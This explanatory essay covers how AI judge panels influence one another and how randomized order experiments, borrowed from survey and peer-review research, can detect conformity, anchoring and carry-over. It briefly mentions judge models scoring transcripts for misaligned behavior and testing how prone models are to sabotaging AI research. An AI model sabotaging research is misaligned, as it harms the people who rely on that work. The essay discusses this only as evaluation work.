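# Using order-randomized experiments to detect social influence among AI evaluators

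## What AI judges are and how one can influence another

An AI judge, or AI evaluator, is a language model that scores, ranks or accepts the outputs of other systems. It reads a question, an answer and usually a rubric (a written list of what to look for), then gives a verdict. The common name for this practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from a 2023 paper. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* compared model verdicts with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of ordinary chatbot users. Strong models agreed with the people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

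Models grade faster and more cheaply than people. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) mentions that leaderboards and decisions about which models are ready to deploy now depend on AI judges. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used a toolbox called Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude since Sonnet 4.5. One model simulates test scenarios, and a judge model scores the transcripts for misaligned behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, uses Petri to estimate how prone models are to sabotaging AI research.

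*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual formats. The judge rates one answer on a scale such as 1 to 10, picks the better of two answers, or rates an answer against a reference answer. Many test suites use only pass or fail verdicts. An item is the answer or pair of answers being judged. To save money, people sometimes put many items into one prompt and ask for a list of verdicts. This practice, called batching, is safe only if a judge would grade each item the same way whatever else it was grading, but Xie and Alanwar (2026) found in *Judged in Company* that the neighboring items often matter.

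Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether she can return earphones, and the chatbot replies that she can, within 30 days. The shop does not take back earphones with a broken seal. Judge B reads the reply alone and rejects it for leaving out this exception. Judge A accepts it. B then gets the same reply with A's acceptance in the prompt, and accepts it.

### Panels that vote and panels that confer

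A panel consists of several judges and a rule, such as a majority vote or an average, that combines their verdicts on the same item. In the simplest panels, no judge sees another's output. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed an early panel of this kind. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) likens it to a jury of diverse models that each score the text independently, to reduce the bias and variance of a single judge. Standard software works the same way. In UK AISI's Inspect testing software, according to the manual page *Model Grading*, each model grades independently and a grade wins only if more than half of the panel returns it. The panel in Microsoft's *Grader* documentation takes one independent verdict from each model and averages them unless the user asks for a majority. On panels like these, B never sees A's acceptance, and the record shows a split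 over the earphones.

In other panels the judges confer, as in ChatEval, a debate system from 2023 in which judges with different assigned personas argue over several turns before a vote or an average. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes a courtroom arrangement with a grader, a critic who acts as prosecutor, and a defender. The closest match to the earphones case is *CollabEval*, a system that Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built at Amazon. Each judge first gives an isolated verdict, made without seeing any other judge's output, along with a confidence score and reasons. If the judges all agree, the process stops. Otherwise they speak in turn. The first reads all the initial verdicts and updates its own, the next reads those plus the update, and so on for up to three rounds. A stronger model decides whatever remains unsettled. Qian and colleagues also tried a round table in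 which one judge gives a verdict and the next agrees with it or revises it, so most judges never give an isolated verdict.

A judge can also inherit a verdict without any discussion, even if nobody intended the judge to see it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that in production systems an earlier score often stays in the prompt of a later call, as a tag on a revised draft, a label from an upstream stage, or the result of a previous round of self-evaluation.

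### Why a borrowed verdict counts for less

How much judge B's acceptance confirms the first judge's depends on how B reached it, though someone who reads "both judges accepted" will tend to take the second acceptance as confirmation of the first.

Suppose half of the chatbot's replies are good, and each judge, working alone, accepts 80% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. An acceptance by A multiplies the odds that a reply is good by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises the probability from 50% to 80%. An independent acceptance by B multiplies the odds by 4 again, raising the probability to 94%. (This assumes that the judges' mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic for models with similar training.) If B simply copies A, the second acceptance adds no information and the probability stays at 80%. In an intermediate case, A's acceptance turns half of B's would-be rejections into acceptances. B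 then accepts 90% of the good replies that A accepted and 60% of the bad ones, so B's acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and the probability rises to 86%, though the report shows "2 of 2" in all three cases.

Hu and Qu (2026) make the same point about groups of AI agents in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Several agents may share a model, a prompt or a retrieved document, so their agreement may be one piece of evidence repeated several times.

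Influence is not in itself a defect. If A noticed that the customer's earphones were still sealed, B is right to change its verdict. Designers let judges confer in the hope of such corrections, and sometimes get them, though the gains can be small. When Qian and colleagues had judges rate the relevance of news summaries, their conferring panel matched the human score 49.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Sonnet alone. On factual consistency, a Mistral model alone did better than the panel, at 55.9% to 48.2%. Whether conferring is worth the loss of independence is therefore an empirical question, and answering it requires knowing why B changed its verdict.

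### Six explanations for one changed verdict

B's change from rejection to acceptance is a reversal, a change from a judge's first verdict to the opposite one. At least six explanations fit these two verdicts, the most obvious being that A persuaded B.

The most mundane explanation is re-run noise, the change in a judge's verdict when someone repeats the identical request. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. UK AISI warns that grades for borderline answers can change from run to run for this reason, and that setting the temperature to zero reduces the disagreement without always eliminating it. If noise is the whole explanation, B will reverse about as often on a second isolated reading as it does after seeing A's verdict, whichever verdict A gave. Asking B to double-check can also change its verdict, even when the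 request adds no new content. Hu and Qu therefore separately measure the effects of a plain re-ask and of a second request padded with six neutral reminders.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, and it is clearest in pairwise choices. Suppose B had been comparing the chatbot's reply with a rival reply, and the prompt that included A's verdict also moved the chatbot's reply to first place. The move could explain why B's verdict changed. Position bias predicts that if the two replies are swapped, B will still prefer whichever is in the same position, regardless of what A said. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring each response in its own prompt.

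When a model writes its verdict on the twelfth item in a batch of 25, its context already contains the other 24 items and its first eleven verdicts. Carry-over is the effect of those earlier verdicts on later ones. Xie and Alanwar give an example of a correct student answer that one small model marked correct when it graded the answer alone, partly correct in two random batches, and correct in a third. By editing single generations, they found that both the texts of the other items and the model's own earlier verdicts affected its decisions; only the second effect is carry-over. Chat history can also affect grades. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that grades for software engineering coursework differed significantly between one continuous chat and independent grading of each submission. For the earphones, if carry-over caused the reversal, B's second verdict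 would depend on what B decided just before it, and the reversal would disappear in a fresh session.

Anchoring is a shift toward a visible score, whether or not that score carries information. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite the classic demonstration by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, while those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%. If A's verdict anchors B in the same way, then a line reading "prior score: 5", attributed to no judge, will also raise B's score, and "prior score: 1" will lower it.

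Conformity is a shift toward a verdict because other judges hold it, beyond any shift the bare score causes. Hu and Qu showed why the comparison with the bare score matters. They had models answer a question, inserted a wrong answer six times, and asked again. In one version each line read only "The answer is X"; in another, numbered people gave the answer; in a third, a panel of experts did. Most of the changes from right to wrong still occurred when no speaker was named. The plain "Person 1" label did not reliably add to them, though the expert panel did. The models were small (at most 9 billion parameters) and were answering questions, not grading, so the relative effects of repetition and attribution may differ for a strong judge. The same comparison still applies to judges. Conformity predicts that B accepts more often when the acceptance is attributed to judge A, or to five judges,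 than when the same verdict appears without a source.

Persuasion is a shift caused by the content of the reasons. Suppose that A had written "the customer says the seal is intact". If this sentence persuades B, B should change its verdict when the sentence is present, even with A's name removed, but not when it sees A's verdict without the sentence. The sentence can persuade B even if it is false. If the customer didn't say this, B's change is a harmful revision, from correct to wrong; if she did, it is a beneficial revision, from wrong to correct. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that unanimous wrong peers harmed a model's answers more than unanimous correct peers improved them. Their simulated peers gave answers without reasons, and they suggest that a bare answer may be enough to unsettle a correct view but not enough to correct a mistaken one. They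 also acknowledge that the questions a model got wrong at first were probably harder, so the gap alone does not show that reasons would have closed it.

A single message from A can contain a score, a speaker and a reason, so the same reversal can have more than one correct explanation. Influence also doesn't always move judges toward agreement. Guerra and colleagues had judges rate the same answers with and without seeing what other agents had said about the question. On one benchmark, one judge rated answers higher when the visible peers were all correct and lower when they were all wrong, while four others did the reverse.

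### Others as evidence, others as pressure

In 1955, the social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard divided conformity into two kinds in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They complained that researchers were lumping the two together as "group" influence. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", and normative influence is influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another". A person can go along with a group while privately disbelieving it, or accept an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to agree. But Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two usually occur together.

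The experimenters separated the two kinds of influence by changing the social setting while keeping the information the same. Students at New York University matched the lengths of lines after hearing three confederates, posing as fellow students, give the same wrong answer on most trials. Other students sat behind partitions, pressed buttons and saw the others' supposed choices as lights on a panel. They made fewer errors in the group's direction. When the experimenters promised theater tickets to the most accurate groups, the average number of these errors behind the partitions rose from 5.9 to 12.5 per student. The lights carried the same information as before, but each student now had a team to let down. Students who wrote down their own judgment before seeing the others' made far fewer such errors, which may matter when an AI judge's first verdict stays in its prompt.

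Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, applied the distinction to language models. They told a model that a meeting would vote on whether to display a banana or an apple, gave it a private preference and reported that others preferred the other fruit. The prompt described either a named ballot, visible to everyone, or a secret one. Four of six models went along with the others more often when the ballot was named. To test informational influence, the researchers told the model either that the others had seen the room and noted its lighting or that the others had not, and five of the six models conformed more with the better-informed group. The researchers generated 120 votes per condition, but they ran five of the six models at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, where repeats of one prompt are nearly identical, so the result is more specific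 to these prompts than the number of votes suggests.

For a model, "normative" can only mean that the verdict shifts when the prompt makes it public or consequential, though the item itself is unchanged. Such a shift doesn't show that the model wants approval or fears a bad review. Much of the text models learn from was written by people who did care about such things, which may be enough to explain the shift. Hu and Qu likewise use "conformity" and "authority" for measurable patterns of revision and make no claim about human-like cognition. In this sense, B's acceptance is normative to the extent that it depends on whether A will see it.

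### What random assignment adds

The logs of a working panel are poor evidence of influence. Qian and colleagues' judges confer only on items where their isolated verdicts disagree, so comparing those items with the rest would mix the effect of conferring with the effect of the items' difficulty.

Random assignment removes that problem. If A has accepted 400 replies, an experimenter can split them at random into two groups of 200. B judges the first group without seeing A's verdicts and the second group after being shown that A accepted each reply. Because the split doesn't depend on the replies' length, difficulty or quality, the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If B accepts 100 replies in the first group and 124 in the second, the difference of 12 percentage points estimates the effect of showing A's acceptance, with some error from chance differences between the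 groups.

Experimenters can improve on this design when the judges are models, because a fresh request carries over nothing from the last one. B can judge all 400 replies both ways, whereas a human reviewer would remember the first reading. Guerra and colleagues use this kind of comparison and liken it to clinical trials in which the doctors who assess patients do not know who received the treatment.

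Randomizing whether B sees A's message measures the effect of the whole message. To tell the explanations apart, the experimenter has to randomize the message's parts. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew the "prior score" in their prompts at random, so it could not carry information about the answer. But their metadata also included an attempt number and a note that the answer was a revision, so they caution that the comparison does not isolate the score.

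An experimenter can randomize speaking order, the order in which judges produce verdicts that later judges read. Qian and colleagues already shuffle it so that no model always goes first. This spreads the advantage of going first across the models but doesn't show how large it is. To measure the advantage, an experimenter has to record each order and compare the verdicts that follow. Survey researchers make a similar comparison with the split ballot, in which random halves of a sample get different wordings or question orders.

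## What order experiments with people established

In 1948 the pollsters Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters from abroad come in and send home the news as they saw it, and whether a Communist country such as Russia should do the same for American reporters. They used a split ballot, in which half of the sample heard the questions in reverse order. When the question about Communist reporters came first, 36% of people would let them in, compared with 73% when it came second.

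Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment about three decades later and found a smaller but still large effect. *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, by the survey researcher Smith, reports that 57% of 174 people would admit Communist reporters when that question came first, compared with 76% of 170 people when it came second. Support for American reporters was 83% when that question came first and 66% when it came second.

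The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness. People find it awkward to demand access for American reporters while refusing it to the other side, so their first answer affects their second. Nobody in the experiment saw another person's answer, so this isn't the kind of social influence that matters for a panel. The closest equivalent in an AI judge is carry-over from one of its own answers to the next.

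Smith also looked at whose answers changed. Among people who would admit Communist reporters, nearly everyone wanted access for Americans in either order (96% and 99%). Among people who would refuse them, 40% wanted access for Americans when the American question came first and only 22% when it came second. Smith can't reliably tell from this comparison where the effect occurred because, as a footnote acknowledges, the order had already changed who was in each group. There were 40 refusers in one half of the sample and 74 in the other, so the two groups of refusers are no longer random samples of the same population. It is easy to make the same mistake with judges by sorting items by a verdict that A's message could have changed. Sorting by a verdict that B gave before seeing the message avoids this.

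### The ways order moves an answer

A September 1997 Gallup poll, the running example in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013), asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Clinton got 50% when his name came first and 57% when it came second. Gore got 68% first and 60% second. The gap between them was 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second. Survey researchers call this narrowing a consistency effect, or assimilation, and call a widening a contrast effect.

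The pollster David Moore, in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (2002), added two types. In an additive effect, each rating is higher when its question comes second, as happened when Gallup asked how many white people dislike black people and how many black people dislike white people. In a subtractive effect, each rating is lower when its question comes second, as happened when people were asked whether the banned baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame.

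The distinction matters to anyone who plans to correct for order by running both orders and averaging. If second place adds 5 points to whichever answer is there, each answer gets the bonus once, so it cancels out. Consistency and contrast effects don't cancel. In the Clinton–Gore poll, Gore led by 10 points in one order and 11 in the other, so his average lead was 10.5 points, well short of the 18-point gap between the two men's ratings when each was asked about first. Similarly, swapping two answers in a judge's prompt removes a constant bonus for a position, but not a tendency to pull the second score toward the first.

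The cause of an order effect may be uncertain even when the effect is clear. Schuman and Presser asked a general question about whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get an abortion, and a specific one about whether a woman should be able to get one if there is a chance of a birth defect. In the counts from Smith (1982), *Conditional Order Effects*, 61% said yes to the general question when it came first and 48% when it came second. Schuman and Presser proposed that people who have just considered birth defects mentally subtract those cases and judge the remaining ones more harshly. This should affect only people who approve of abortion for birth defects, but Smith found that support fell by 13 points both among people who approved and among people who did not. The second group is small (99 people across the two orders), so its drop is only about two standard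 errors from zero, but it still casts doubt on the subtraction explanation. A contrast effect, in which wanting no more children seems a weaker reason after people consider a birth defect, would fit both groups.

Researchers also vary the order of the answer options within a question. A primacy effect favors early options, and a recency effect favors late ones. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analyzed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys and found mostly recency effects, concentrated in questions that were hard to understand. That makes sense on the telephone, where the last option is the one still in memory. In a judge comparing two answers, this kind of order effect is the position bias described in the previous section.

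Order effects are less common than the famous examples suggest. Smith reports that Schuman and Presser checked 113 attitude questions whose context happened to vary in a 1971 Detroit survey. Eight shifted significantly at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about six. Smith's own search of 358 questions in a 1988 national survey found 14 significant shifts, of which perhaps six were real. These are probably underestimates, because order matters most among closely related questions, and surveys keep those together in a fixed order. Still, anyone who tests a judge on dozens of criteria should expect chance alone to produce a few impressive order effects.

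### The QQ equality

Most findings about question order are a list of examples, each with its own explanation. The "QQ equality" (for "quantum question") is an exception, because it makes a numerical prediction that applies to any pair of yes/no questions. Take questions A and B. The equality is:

P(A yes, B no) + P(A no, B yes) when A comes first = P(A yes, B no) + P(A no, B yes) when B comes first.

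Under the QQ equality, the share of people who give different answers to the two questions should be the same in both orders. Approval rates can still change, because order can turn people who would have said yes twice into people who say no twice. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that in the Clinton–Gore poll, the share giving different answers was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other.

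Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum measurement, without claiming that brains are quantum computers. They represent a person's belief as an arrow of length 1 and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that direction. After the person answers, the arrow points in the direction of that answer, and the next question starts from there. In their toy example, 70% of people say yes to Clinton and 96% say yes to Gore when each comes first. The two "yes" directions are 45 degrees apart, so half of the people say yes to whichever question comes second, regardless of their first answer. Half the people therefore give mixed answers in either order, which satisfies the equality.

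The prediction has no adjustable parameters, so it could easily have failed. Wang, Solloway and colleagues found that it held up well in 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments, in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. The surveys had between 651 and 3,006 respondents each, according to *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016). *Does the coexistence of literal and figurative meanings in metaphor comprehension yield novel meaning?* reports that a separate test on how people interpret metaphors, with 949 usable responses, also came close to the predicted line.

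The equality fits the first of the two examples above much better than the second. In Schuman and Presser's reporter experiment, 10% of people gave mixed answers when the Communist question came first and 12% when it came second. The difference is smaller than its standard error (3.4 points), even though both approval rates moved by 17 points or more. In the abortion experiment, 38% gave mixed answers when the birth-defect question came first and 29% when it came second, a difference of 9 points with a standard error of 3.8. Order changed the answers to the general question and left the birth-defect answers almost untouched, so people moved from "yes, yes" to "yes, no" and nobody moved the other way.

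Defenders of the equality explain failures like this by saying that it applies only if the preceding answer alone changes the context. When the Rose and Jackson poll broke the equality, Wang and Busemeyer pointed out that interviewers had given background facts about each player. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the background could equally count as part of each question, in which case the equality should have held. I think the objection has force, because the prediction is less strict than it looks if one can decide after the fact what belongs to the question.

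A bigger limitation is that passing the test doesn't identify a mechanism. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* proposes ordinary models in which people sometimes repeat their previous choice, and Kang proves that one simple version satisfies the equality exactly. Suppose a judge would accept item A 50% of the time and item B 70% of the time when it sees each alone, but copies its previous verdict 20% of the time. B's acceptance rate then drops to 66% when B comes second, and A's rises to 54% when A does. The two verdicts differ 40% of the time in either order, so the judge would pass the test through carry-over alone, without any need for quantum theory. Simple repetition is a poor account of the human polls, however. Kang notes that it predicts larger shifts when the two questions' approval rates are further apart, and that Wang and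 colleagues found almost no such relationship. If the judge copies acceptances more readily than rejections, the equality generally fails, so a failure may hint at the form of the carry-over.

Kang tried the test on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with 18 pairs of questions. Thirteen pairs violated the equality by more than the preset margin of 2 points. But for 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer with over 99% probability in most of Kang's measurements. Question order can shift the spread of opinion in a poll of 1,000 people a little, whereas this model mostly had one answer, which either stayed the same or flipped entirely. Swapping which letter stood for which option also changed the result on 4 of the 13 pairs that used letters. I therefore treat the violations as evidence more about the measurement than about how the model makes judgments.

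### The ICML 2020 trial

In a group discussion, speaking order also determines who hears whom. Early laboratory studies found that the first solution anyone proposed predicted the group's decision better than the average of the members' private opinions did. But the first speakers had volunteered, and people who volunteer to go first may be more assertive throughout the discussion. When the psychologist Suzanne Weisband picked the first speaker at random in a 1992 experiment, that person had much less influence than a self-selected one. Everyone knew the choice was random, though, which may have weakened the speaker's authority.

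The largest trial with human evaluators avoided both problems. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) describes this trial, which took place at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020. Reviewers first score each paper from 1 to 6 on their own. They then read one another's reviews and the authors' response, discuss the paper in an anonymous online forum, and may revise their scores. The researchers defined "herding" as the final decision moving toward the opinion of whoever opens the discussion.

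The experiment covered 1,544 of the 4,625 papers still under review. These were borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed, with an average score between 2.7 and 4.5, at least one score of 3 or lower, and at least one of 4 or higher. The papers were randomly split into two groups. For the 755 papers in the positive group, the program chairs emailed the most positive reviewer and asked them to open the discussion. For the 789 in the negative group, the chairs asked the most negative reviewer. The chosen reviewers had two days before the others learned that the discussion was open.

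The chairs then asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme to contribute, whether or not the first reviewer had done as asked. This second request was meant to balance participation, since many reviewers never post in these discussions. If the chairs had emailed only the openers, more enthusiasts would have taken part in the positive group, and a higher acceptance rate could have come from who participated rather than who spoke first. Reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the discussions) didn't know about the experiment.

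Since the chairs could only ask, the researchers had to check that the requests changed who opened the discussion without changing who took part.

| | Positive group | Negative group |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 755 | 789 |
| Most positive reviewer opened | 53% | 9% |
| Most negative reviewer opened | 15% | 59% |
| Opener's average initial score | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Most positive reviewer took part | 79% | 79% |
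| Most negative reviewer took part | 87% | 84% |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |
| Change in average score | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Change in spread of scores (standard deviation) | −0.23 | −0.21 |

The requests worked, as the openers' scores differed between the groups by 1.27 points on a six-point scale, while participation was about the same. The acceptance rate was 4 percentage points lower in the positive group (95% confidence interval from 8 points lower to 1 point higher), whereas herding predicts a higher rate. The p-value was .122 in the 2020 preprint by Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues and .104 in the published version, which used a different test. The preprint also has a stricter analysis of 937 papers, in which no reviewer was the target of requests on more than one paper, and the acceptance rates were 21% and 26% (p = .079).

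If anything, the first speaker's opinion backfired. Stelmakh and colleagues mention a possible explanation. First speakers who were negative raised their own scores by 0.20 on average, and those who were positive lowered theirs by 0.10, so others may have followed the direction of that change. They don't claim to have shown this, and the difference may well be due to chance.

Taken at face value, the interval around the null result allows the requests a herding effect of about 1 percentage point at most, although a trial of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about 6 points. Because the requests changed the opener for fewer than half of the papers, the effect of actually switching from the most negative opener to the most positive could be as large as a little over 2 points, if the requests acted only through the choice of opener. This is good evidence against a large first-speaker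 effect among these reviewers. It may not carry over to a panel in which judges read a first verdict before forming their own, because the ICML reviewers had already committed themselves in writing, and the opening message often told them little they couldn't have read in the reviews.

The organizers' summary, *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process*, goes further and concludes that "no specific measures to counteract herding in peer-review discussions are needed". That is reasonable if "herding" means only deference to the first speaker, but it doesn't mean that reviewers have no influence on one another.

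To see why, suppose three reviewers score a paper 5, 3 and 1, and each moves halfway to the average during the discussion. They end at 4, 3 and 2 no matter who spoke first. The order contrast is zero because comparing the groups subtracts out any influence they share, even though two of the three scores changed because of what other people thought. This process would produce a pattern like the one in the last row of the table, where the spread of scores fell by about a fifth, and by nearly the same amount in both groups.

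The fall in spread doesn't prove that reviewers influenced one another either, because they were also reading the authors' response at the time. To separate the two effects, the conference would have needed a third group of papers whose reviewers saw the response but not one another's reviews. For the same reason, an experiment on a panel of AI judges needs a group in which the judges can't see one another's judgments.

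Convergence also doesn't mean that the decisions got better. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of hospital care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between them. If reviewers were converging on the right answer, different pairs should have moved closer to each other as well. The same check is easy to run with AI judges by having several separate panels assess the same items and measuring whether conferring brings the panels closer together or only the judges within each panel.

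### Experiments that changed the visible score

Two other experiments varied whether people saw a score, and what the score was, instead of who spoke first. Both found substantial influence.

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published theirs in *Science* in 2013 as *Social Influence Bias*. They worked with a news site where users vote comments up or down and can see the running total. Over five months, 101,281 new comments went at random into three groups: some got an artificial upvote as soon as they appeared, some got an artificial downvote, and most got neither. The first person to see a comment was 32% more likely to vote it up if it had the fake upvote. The advantage persisted, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them. (The Music Lab experiment, which showed people how often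 others had downloaded songs, is a close relative.)

The researchers assigned the first vote at random, so it contained no information about the comment's quality, and it came with no argument. This rules out persuasion. The experiment can't distinguish anchoring on a number from conformity with the person who supposedly voted, because a vote on a public site both changes the score and expresses someone's opinion. Upvotes and downvotes also had different effects, so an experiment that only added upvotes would have overstated how easily these users followed the crowd, and one that only added downvotes would have understated it.

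Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues ran the closest human analogue of the earphones example in *Social Influence among Experts* (2019). They recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to review research proposals. Each reviewer scored a proposal alone, then saw scores that the researchers had made up and attributed to other reviewers, and could then revise. Reviewers changed their own score 47% of the time.

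This is compatible with the ICML result because the two trials measured different effects. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured what happens when experts see scores that disagree with theirs, whereas at ICML everyone could see the other reviews and only the order of speaking varied. Experts can be quite responsive to their colleagues' opinions without being affected by who speaks first. For a panel of judges, I would therefore test the effect of seeing another verdict before testing the effect of order. If seeing another verdict has no effect, the order in which judges see verdicts can hardly matter, but order could have no effect even if seeing another verdict does.

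### Asking the same respondent again

All of these experiments compare groups of people or papers, so they show only the net effect of order. If order turned 10% of people from yes to no and another 10% from no to yes, a split ballot would show no effect. Smith suspected that this happens. In one survey, asking first about feeling alienated from society lowered confidence in big companies overall but seemed to raise it among the least alienated people. That reversal comes from only 108 people and could be due to chance, so Smith's suspicion is plausible but unproven.

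As a remedy, Smith proposed in 1982 asking the same people in both orders, using four sequences in which each respondent answers both questions twice. But a repeated answer depends on what came before it, which is the effect the experimenter wants to remove. Researchers disagree about how. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, treat it as a basic property of many opinion questions that people repeat their earlier answer, even with another question in between. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this by asking 325 people one question, then a second, then the first again. They report that the question in the middle does make the repeated answer less certain, contrary to earlier claims.

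A model can be asked each question with no memory of earlier ones, so an experimenter can count how many of B's verdicts change in each direction. But asking one judge about one reply 1,000 times is more like interviewing one stubborn person 1,000 times than polling 1,000 people, as Kang's near-deterministic answers illustrate. The variety that a survey gets from its respondents has to come from using different items and more than one model as the judge.

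## Setting up the experiment: what to randomize and what to compare

Models with similar training make similar mistakes, so judges that have never seen one another's output can still agree much more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. A unanimous verdict from nine judges therefore doesn't prove that they influenced one another or that the verdict is right.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared mistakes among nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and a model was counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of them. The models worked separately, yet all nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than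 one. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent.

A formula from survey sampling converts this overlap into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes, which is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when both judges always err on the same items. Averaging k votes divides their variance by k if the votes are independent, but by less if they are correlated. The formula gives the number of independent votes that would reduce the variance by the same amount. In Kohli's panel r was 0.391, so the nine judges supplied 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the number of effective votes approaches 1/r, or about 2.6 here, as the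 panel grows.

Using judges from different developers didn't solve the problem. The two judges whose mistakes were most correlated were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (r = 0.603). Ambiguous sentences explain only a little of the overlap, since the panel still had just 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. No judge saw another's label, so none of the overlap is social influence, although Kohli calls the pattern "herding".

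*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) found similar overlap when judges accept false claims. Three small models checked 300 claims in which the researchers had altered a number and 300 in which they had altered a name. All three models accepted the same altered-number claim 3 times as often as independent judges would have, and the same altered-name claim 18 times as often, although the correlations were similar (0.402 and 0.368). The ratio depends heavily on how often each judge errs. If each judge accepts half of the false claims, three independent judges would all accept the same claim 12.5% of the time, so the ratio can't exceed 4. If each accepts 10%, that figure falls to 0.1%, and the ratio can reach 100.

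A panel's logs can't show how much of its agreement comes from influence. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem, because a group's average behavior partly reflects the behavior of its own members. Suppose each judge's acceptance rate for an item is b times the panel's average rate plus c times the item's quality. The panel's average is then c/(1 − b) times the quality. If acceptance rises by 8 percentage points with each point of quality, b = 0 and c = 8 fits the logs perfectly, and so does b = 0.5 and c = 4. With the first pair of values, the judges ignore one another, while with the second, mutual influence accounts for half of the rise. Collecting more logs wouldn't help, because both pairs predict the same verdicts. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) lists controlled experiments as one of the other sources of evidence.

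### Four orders to randomize

| Order | What the experimenter shuffles | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate order | The answers within one prompt | Position bias |
| Item order | The items within a batch | Carry-over and other effects of neighboring items |
| Speaking order | Which judge gives its verdict first | An advantage from speaking before the others |
| Display order | Finished messages within a prompt | A preference for messages at the top or bottom |

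Candidate order matters only when a judge compares answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that when judges from four families of open models compared pairs of answers in both orders, the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs. Random indecision alone can't explain a rate this high, because a judge that picks a given answer with probability p on each reading will contradict itself across two independent readings with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%.

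Before counting reversals, the experimenter has to translate each verdict of "first" or "second" into the answer it refers to, as *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) does. Otherwise a judge that always picks the first answer will look perfectly consistent.

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, with the item order randomized anew for each batch. The model accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance.

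Part of that gap could appear even if the judge had no memory, because a proposal can't follow itself. Suppose the judge always accepted the same 21 proposals and rejected the other 9. After a rejection, 21 of the 29 remaining proposals would be acceptable (72%), compared with 20 of 29 after an acceptance (69%). This artifact can account for at most 3.4 of the 6.4 points. The 95% interval for the gap, 3.9 to 8.9 points, is entirely above 3.4, so the preceding item probably has some effect. Comparing each proposal's acceptance rate after an acceptance with its own rate after a rejection would remove the artifact.

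In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model answer multiple-choice questions in turn, with the stronger model speaking either first or last. The researchers also recorded what each model answered alone, to identify the questions on which the stronger and weaker models disagreed before any discussion. On those questions, the group adopted the stronger model's answer 80% of the time when it spoke first and 59% when it spoke last.

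This difference is the total effect of speaking order, including its effect through what the models write. A model that speaks second may write a different message because of what it has read, and that message then affects the next speaker. Xu and colleagues weakened the estimate by leaving out debates that ended on an answer neither side had started with. Speaking order could affect which debates end that way, so the remaining debates may not be fully comparable.

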